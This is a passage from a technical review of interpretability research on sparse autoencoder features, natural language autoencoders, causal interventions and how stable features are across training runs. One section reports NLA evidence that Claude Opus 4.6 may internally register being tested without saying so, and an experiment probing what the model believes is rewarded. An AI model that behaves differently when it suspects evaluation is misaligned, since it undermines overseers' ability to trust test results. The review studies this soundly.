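| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, which suggests that these scores depend on its meaning. Drawing new examples made a large difference. Except in fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest-scoring on another. Scores also agreed poorly between collections of text, even between two collections of general web text. Low agreement is easier to explain when the collections differ in subject, because a feature for legal text may rarely activate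 on computer code.

Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, on every measure and for both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. A small difference in scores between two papers could therefore easily come from their choice of examples. The scores may still be sensitive to design, since the three designs compared may be about equally easy to describe.

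This may be compatible with Chanin's audit, in which SAEBench's interpretation score varied by only 0.5% between runs. That score is an average over many features, so it can stay stable even when the scores of individual features change. Van der Ben and colleagues also found a stable average, with Pythia's detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of text. The average may be good enough for comparing SAEs under identical settings, but a researcher who wants to use a particular feature needs to repeat the test for that feature.

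### Scores against expert judgement

A repeatable score could still disagree with a careful reader's judgement. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to assess an SAE with 16,384 features for the model Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had described each feature, and each description had three scores. The researchers each spent about two hours examining features and pairs of features, and a classifier then extended their judgements to the rest.

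In all three experts' results, about half of the features were categorized as "well-explained". Most of the others were "noisy", meaning their activating passages had no coherent pattern, so no short description could be right. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features using only fixed cut-offs on scores and on the similarity of feature directions, they identified just 10% of the noisy features and categorized 58% of them as well explained. In the experts' results, between 67% and 87% of the noisy features were identified.

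These percentages come from 233 features that one of the paper's authors labelled with help from a language model, so they measure agreement with one careful reader's labels. The cut-offs were also meant for preliminary screening, and stricter ones would presumably let fewer noisy features through. The estimate that half of the features are well explained is even rougher, because it relies on the classifier. The experts' own labels matched the reference labels fairly well (F1 of 0.60 to 0.65), but the classifier's did not (0.23 to 0.29).

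The experts also found a kind of error that scoring descriptions one at a time would not reveal. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another was active only on "state". Each description looked accurate on its own, but an expert who compared the two features saw that the first was active on every "sta" word except "state", which looks like a case of absorption.

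The experts also made mistakes. One read the proposed description "missing" before reading the passages for a feature, found few matches, and rejected the description. After looking more closely, the expert found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The two experts who read the passages first did not make this mistake.

### Text that identifies an activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation instead of a feature. Its training rewards text from which a second model can rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Users may still take it as a sign that the text is true.

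One example is a description with two parts. The first links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second describes it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If we replaced the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the falsity itself would not lower the score, which would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

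The developers' evidence partly supports this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check an NLA's claims about the text Claude Opus 4.6 was reading. False claims were common, and training did not make them rarer. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests some pressure towards truth. But false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstruction depends mainly on getting the subject right.

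*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) runs two tests on a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Both feed descriptions to the NLA's own reconstructor and check which one gives a result closer to the real activation. In the first test, the correct description gave a closer result than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The second, harder test compared the correct description with copies in which one claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave the closer result only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval (47% to 73%) includes the 50% expected by chance.

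This test assumes that the NLA's original description is true. If the NLA had wrongly written "trademark", there would be no reason for that word to do better than "copyright", so some of the failures may come from false original descriptions. Either way, a good reconstruction doesn't show that the details are right.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result without assuming that the original claims were true. The study changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an NLA for the same model, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to depend on the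 general subject. Many of the details may not be in the activation, in which case the NLA has to guess them.

Dingeto also found that NLAs in small artificial models used false words as a private code that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. An independently trained reconstructor relied on these words much less. Denamganaï found no strong sign of such a code in a full-sized NLA, consistent with the earlier paraphrasing tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

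### Claims about the model's own state

The more interesting claims in a description are about the model itself, for instance that it suspects it is being tested, and can't be checked by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe this suspicion directly, so they tested whether NLA descriptions mentioned it more often in situations where the model was more likely to have it. The descriptions suggested awareness of testing in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model itself never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic usually reduced the percentage of transcripts whose descriptions suggested awareness.

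This is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference need not be a belief. A state that represents artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests with known answers for an NLA on Qwen3-8B. In one, the model judged a writer's age group, the writer's native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently brought out information that the model had but did not use when asked directly.

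Another test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, which the researchers could check by removing the hint. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell after that point, although the reconstructions kept improving. After the early stages of training, better reconstructions did not reliably mean more useful descriptions.

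Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make the descriptions more accurate by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, mostly by becoming vague. For example, a description that had named specific universities and clubs became one about an "academic event or presentation announcement". Adding the reward only for 50 rounds at the end raised accuracy substantially with little extra vagueness. But the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the rewards and later graded the claims, so some of the gain may come from the NLA learning which claims that model accepts.

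Dingeto trains the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial models, new NLAs then stated these facts almost perfectly. In Pythia-160M they were right only 44 to 46% of the time, up from nearly zero without the extra training. A simple linear classifier could read the facts much more reliably, so it could serve as a check on what the NLA writes. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it changes the model it is meant to help explain.

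### What a good score supports

If a feature's description scores well on varied examples, including passages that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature, and scores far better than shuffled descriptions, we can reasonably conclude that on similar text the feature is usually active where the description applies and inactive elsewhere.

Even this may not hold when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features of TopK SAEs for GPT-2 remained active. Among rare features, 65% of activations remained when the SAE allowed 32 active features at a time, but only 50% did when it allowed 128. Many of the lost activations had ranked near the bottom of the top 128, so a small change in the scores was enough to remove them. Some features respond to particular words and should turn off when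 a paraphrase removes those words. But if a feature described as "complaints about late deliveries" turns off when a customer rephrases the complaint, the description is too broad.

A description can score well even if it names the wrong property, as long as that property always accompanies the one the feature responds to. If every legal passage in the test also had unusually long sentences, "long sentences" might score as well as "legal text". Testing the feature on legal notices with short sentences and on long sentences from novels would show which property it responds to.

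The score also does not depend on whether the category is natural or whether the network uses the feature. The description "legal text or marmalade" would keep its balanced accuracy of 1.00 even if later layers ignored the feature.

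## Changing a feature and watching the network

A feature can be active on exactly the inputs its label describes without affecting the network's output, because later layers respond only to some directions in the activation. In the earlier example, the activation was (3, 1, 2), and the feature with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) had strength 2.5. Suppose the rest of the network uses only the activation's score against the weights (0.8, 0, −0.6), which is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Subtracting the feature's contribution, (1.5, 0, 2), leaves (1.5, 1, 0), and the score is still 1.2. Removing the feature would therefore not change the output, even if "legal text" described its activity perfectly.

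Researchers look for a feature's effect by changing the feature and running the rest of the network. Ablation sets the feature's strength to zero to test whether the network depends on the feature at its ordinary strength. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active. Swapping replaces the feature's strength with its value on another input. For example, if a feature with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has strength 2.5 on one passage and 0.5 on a second, swapping in the second value subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the first passage's activation.

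We also have to choose what to compare the output after ablation with. In the example, the SAE reconstructed the activation as (2.7, 0.9, 2), and removing the feature from this reconstruction leaves (1.2, 0.9, 0). If we compared the output for (1.2, 0.9, 0) with the output for the original activation, the difference would include the SAE's reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the output after ablation with the output for the full reconstruction.

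### Changing the country but not the language

If a feature represents a city's country, swapping it should change the model's answer about the country and leave its other answers about the city alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this into a test. They ran the language model Llama 2 7B on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and recorded the candidate feature's value. They then gave the model a question about Paris and replaced the feature's value there with the one from Tokyo. If the question is about the country, the answer should change from France to Japan. If it is about the language people speak in Paris, the answer should still be French. The score is

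½ × (share of target answers that change correctly + share of other answers that stay the same).

A feature that changes the country in 70% of cases and preserves the other facts in 80% scores 75%.

The best method in the study, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 60.1% on entities it had not seen in training. DAS learns a set of directions by adjusting them until swaps produce the desired answers. This version also trained the directions to leave other answers unchanged. Features from an SAE scored 48.6%, no better than an edit that does nothing, which scores about 50%.

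This SAE was small, and a classifier had chosen its features for what they predicted rather than for their effects on the network. Later versions of the test choose features by intervention, and their reported scores are higher, although partly random SAEs can match those scores. A good score may also depend on many features. In Hoang and colleagues' study, this procedure selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features for the country of a city, depending on the SAE design, so a good score does not show that any single feature represents the country.

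Country and language were hard to separate. Directions trained to change one also changed the other, even when the training penalised this, though language and continent could be separated. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs of attributes, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. This may not be a fault. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese, so a model that reasonably infers language from country would fail this part of the test.

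### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions to look for an intermediate step in a model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have memorised this answer, or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

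The researchers had trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's processing blocks. They traced which features contributed to the answer and sorted them by hand into groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". In their diagram, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the diagram described the transcoder, they tested the diagram's predictions on Haiku itself.

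The researchers first suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original strength, which goes further than removing them. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital" directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

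For the substitution, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. We would expect this change if the model looks up the capital of whichever state is represented at the intermediate step. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain it, although they also found signs that the model uses such a link alongside the two-step route.

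Šekrst and Geld treat this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the test could have failed. Although the features belong to the transcoder, the real model produces the answer "Sacramento". It is less clear how typical the result is. Some substitutions needed a stronger intervention, notably when the replacement was not a US state, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

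### From rabbit to mouse

The same study found evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green", one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding a planned word at that point made the line end with it 70% of the time.

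Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction, Δ, and they steered with it at the line break:

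h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the model's real activation, ‖h‖ is its length, and α sets the size of the change as a fraction of that length. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The direction came only from the changed words, so the edit must have reached something that affects the rhyme. But if the edit had given the model a coherent new plan, the new line should have been coherent too, and often it was not. A stricter test, which replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same test worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning. The choice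 of layer may therefore explain part of the failure on Opus 4.6, though the plan could also be spread over several words, or the reconstruction could be too inaccurate.

### What a feature detects and what it does

The Texas features affected the output in roughly the way their description suggested, but many features do not. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. A feature can play one role without the other because the encoder row that activates it need not match the decoder direction it adds.

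Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine these weights without running any text through the model. They compare a feature's encoder row with the model's vector for each input token to find which tokens tend to activate the feature. They then compare its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens to find which ones the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words.

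About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens like this, though the share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers tended to match coherent groups of input tokens, and those in late layers coherent groups of output tokens. This pattern across layers was less sensitive to the choice of cut-offs.

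To check the predictions, the researchers removed features that promoted a coherent group of tokens, each on the prompt where it was most active. As a control, they removed features of similar size that were active at the same position but did not promote such a group. Removing the features that promoted a coherent group had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The effect may be weaker on ordinary prompts. Some features that do not promote a coherent group change which earlier words the next layer attends to. Neither a list of promoted tokens nor a description of the feature's activity would reveal this.

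A feature's effect can also change with context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. If a feature always pushed the output the same way, these changes would lie along one line. Few features behaved like this in any of the three SAE designs tested on Gemma-2-2B. Features linked to stored facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. Features linked to operations, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase, mostly had scattered effects.

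The copying features may still have a stable function despite the scatter. If a feature helps to copy "enlarged" in one prompt and "find" in another, removing it will lower the score of a different word each time, even though its function is the same. The two groups of features also came from different selection procedures, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a feature with a clear description and a real effect will steer the model predictably.

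### Edits that create their own effects

An edit can also change the output by a route the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active, and "B" otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two, and replaces a negative result with zero, so it is inactive on all four activations.

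The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the network's output to "A". This does not confirm that the direction carries the distinction between the classes, because the two units that normally signal A are still inactive. The output comes entirely from the third unit, which now has the value 0.5. Changing the last entry from −0.5 to 0, the lowest value it naturally takes, makes the third unit inactive again and returns the output to "B".

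Strong steering clearly carries this risk, and Grant and colleagues note that some of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments multiplied feature values by up to 15. Swapping uses only values that occur naturally, but it can combine them in unnatural ways. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such departures in DAS, in SAE reconstructions and in steering with the difference between two averages. Some are harmless because they are in directions that later layers don't use, so they don't affect the answer.

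In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a search for directions that change a network's output can find one that acts through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

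We now swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two values, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third value would have given the same output, but here the third value has not changed. The output changes because the first value differs between the inputs, and the swap adds part of that difference to the dormant second value, which affects the output.

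Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about the mango, where the model has to name the person mentioned only once. Swapping along a direction that DAS had learned in one processing block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Yet swapping the block's entire activation slightly increased that preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction learned in the main stream of activations, to which every block adds its output, passed the same check, with a reduction of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

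Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The definition is hard to apply because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one. They reply that in a real network such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

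Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general explanation of why replacing part of an activation can have a larger effect than replacing all of it. Suppose an output score is 2a − b, and replacing the whole activation raises a by 3 and b by 2, so the score rises by 4. Replacing a alone would raise the score by 6, because b would not increase and lower it. The effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. A larger effect therefore doesn't show that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

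Training that rewards large effects selects such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a direction that DAS learned just before the output shifted the model's output on film reviews three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect of replacing the whole input. They found the same across 14 models. SAE training ignores effects on the output, so it doesn't have this bias, but a researcher who searches thousands of features for the largest effect could reintroduce it. Comparing each result with a swap of the whole activation helps guard against this and takes little extra work.

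### What an effect says about the feature

Even a real effect can fit several accounts of what a feature represents. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, followed by a request for a random odd number. The model answered 42. The NLA's description mentioned the reward, and steering with a version edited to penalise even numbers changed the model's answers. The researchers took this as evidence about what the model believed would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the task's instructions or a disposition to give even numbers, since steering would have the same effect in each case. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt.

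To separate some of these accounts, one could also apply the same steering and ask the model which numbers the formula rewards. If the steering only disposes the model to give even numbers, we would not expect that answer to change. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, interventions, like descriptions, cannot separate properties that always vary together, such as sentiment and topic when every positive text is about films and every negative one is about politics.

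Interventions mainly support only one of the claims people make when they call a feature real, which is that the network uses it. They do not show that the feature carries information. The second value in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is always 0, so it carries no information about the input, but setting it to another number changes the output. Steering alone is therefore weak evidence of use. The evidence is stronger if removing the feature at its ordinary strength also has the predicted effect, and if a swap leaves the activation within its natural range. Even then, the network may be using a gerrymandered category, such as "legal text or marmalade".

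## Whether two runs find the same features

An SAE's training starts from random weights, so researchers can repeat it with a different random seed and compare the two dictionaries. If the first run finds a feature that responds to both contracts and recipes, and the network really has such a feature, we would expect a second run to find it too. If the second run instead finds one feature for contracts and another for recipes, the combined feature may reflect the SAE's starting weights more than the network. To count such cases, researchers need a rule for deciding when two features are the same.

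### Direction, inputs and effect

Two features from different runs can have nearly the same decoder direction, be active on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the network when removed. A pair can match in one of these ways and differ in another. In the earlier example of "animal" and "dog", two dictionaries had "dog" features that were active on the same inputs although their directions were 45 degrees apart. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, created the opposite case by taking a trained SAE for an image model and shuffling its encoder rows among the features without changing the decoder directions. Each feature in the altered copy had the same direction as its original but a different pattern of activity. Removing the two features did not have nearly the same effect in any of 640 pairs.

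To compare two features, Li takes the squared difference between their contributions to each activation (strength times direction), adds this up over many inputs, and divides by the total squared contribution of the first feature. If every direction has length 1, the result, called the layer error, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' lists of strengths, and r is the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. Suppose the first feature has strengths 1 and 2 on two inputs, and the second has strengths 2 and 1. Both lists have length √5, so r = 1, and ρ = (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.8. If c = 0.9, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.56. Li accepts a pair only if the error is at most 0.25, so this pair fails despite its high decoder cosine. If the two features had identical strengths, the error would be 0.2 and the pair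 would pass.

This bound is much stricter than the usual cut-off for calling two features the same, a cosine of 0.7. For given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². A pair with a decoder cosine of c = 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features' strengths rise and fall together perfectly (ρ = 1).

### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

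The order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary, so the twelfth feature of one run has no special connection with the twelfth feature of another. The simplest way to pair them is to take each feature in the first dictionary and pick the one in the second with the highest decoder cosine. Several features can then end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. The two rules can disagree, as these invented cosines show:

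| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Feature A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The best-match rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this one-to-one pairing totals 1.4 and the other totals 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.7, the best-match rule finds a counterpart for both features, while the Hungarian algorithm finds one only for A2.

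Real dictionaries rarely contain such conflicts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found almost the same share of matched features with either rule. Including the encoder in the comparison matters far more. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied a looser and a stricter rule to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one version, 48% of the features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but fewer than 2% were shared under the stricter rule.

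### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. Two TopK SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features under the strict rule. SAEs with 131,072 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In the Pythia SAEs, most pairs were either close counterparts or nearly unrelated, so the low overlap is not mainly due to borderline cases.

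As Paulo and Belrose trained more SAEs, the share of features found in only one run fell slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. The share seemed to be levelling off above zero, which suggests that some features would have no counterpart however many runs were added.

A feature that appears in only one run can still have a clear meaning. One run found a feature for articles and other words common in disclaimers, licences and court documents, and its description had a detection score of 0.91. The feature paired with it in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would have missed the first feature. On average, though, features found in more runs had better descriptions.

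Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% to 29% over this range. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features would stay the same with more training.

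Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure of agreement, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to choose the same partner but sets no minimum cosine. It gave 67% agreement with 5 million activations and 83% with 50 million. These percentages are weak evidence of shared features. One matched pair combined a feature that responded to medical topics with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both features also had the same position in their dictionaries. This is unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of features, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, some of the agreement comes from those shared starting weights.

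Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's widely used public collection, began from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier study's success in matching features across layers depended on the shared seed.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

With only two runs, we can't distinguish a feature that nearly always appears from one that appears half the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in a chosen run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. This share averaged about 0.75. Roughly half of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10%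 were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. They removed more because unstable features were active less than half as often. The features' descriptions also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

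Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one better than description scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many features still had descriptions with high detection scores.

The directions of unstable features may vary between runs because the data don't determine them individually. In a simple example, one run finds three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second run finds (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction in the first run has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so no features count as shared at a cut-off of 0.7. But each set is a rotation of the other, and both span the same three-dimensional space.

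Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned from the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among another run's.

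In GPT-2, however, the shared region is far larger than a plane. The unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, so knowing that a feature lies in the shared region does little to identify it. Gerasimov and colleagues present the experiment as evidence for one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

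### Splitting a feature and taking it apart

When two runs use dictionaries of different sizes, the larger dictionary can also have several narrower features in place of a broad one, which is called feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three features in its place, including one for letters in base64 text and one for digits.

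In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger SAEs only split features or also find new ones. They defined a canonical set of features as unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it can be broken down further). They compared two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger SAE, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, while adding features that did have a close counterpart usually made them worse because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

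The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, but that does not settle whether a canonical set of features exists, since 768 features could be too few to hold it. The evidence about atomicity is more direct. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for "Einstein" into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

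Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features that small SAEs learn directly from GPT-2. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may lie outside the listed parts. The decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the parts instead of the whole. A layer might represent "Einstein" as a unit and give it a direction close to those of related concepts.

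Leask and colleagues attribute the composite features to the pressure for sparsity, as in the earlier example of "blue square". They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Testing the atomic theory

According to the atomic theory, SAE features vary because each dictionary recovers only part of a fixed set of features. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of this theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts.

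The first prediction was that many features of a small SAE should persist in every larger one. For each of two models, the researchers compared an SAE with 4,096 features to five larger SAEs. In one model, 73% of the small SAE's directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs, and in the other model 69% did. When the researchers compared where the features were active instead of their directions, 60% and 66% persisted.

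The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both collections. Across five collections, each pair of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of its directions. With principal component analysis (PCA) on the same collections, the shared portion was never more than 15% and typically about 1%. This suggests that the overlap between SAEs does not come only from similarities between the collections. But PCA is a fairly weak baseline, because its directions depend on the overall pattern of variation in a collection.

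According to the third prediction, a broad feature that disappears through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. In the smallest SAE, the best feature for inputs beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features this fell to 24%, and with 131,072 it was back to 95%. But the researchers had also allowed more features to be active at once in the larger SAEs. When they used the same limit in the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared, so it may have been due more to the limit on active features than to the size of the dictionary.

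All three predictions held, but they were not very precise. The proofs guarantee only that some common features persist, which is too weak to imply a figure like 70%. We might also expect many common features to persist if SAEs find useful but non-atomic clusters. The return of a lost feature is more surprising, so it supports the theory better, but Peng and colleagues found it only in some cases. They have not yet tested the theory on the token-by-token activations inside a language model, where most of the evidence for instability comes from.

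### Testing for the same effect

Li's output test compares features by their effects on a model's output, rather than by their directions or activity as in the studies so far. The researcher removes a feature from one layer of an image model, runs the remaining layers, and records how the output changes, then does the same with the feature's partner from another seed. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. For example, a pair just passes if the second removal changes the output in the same direction but by half as much.

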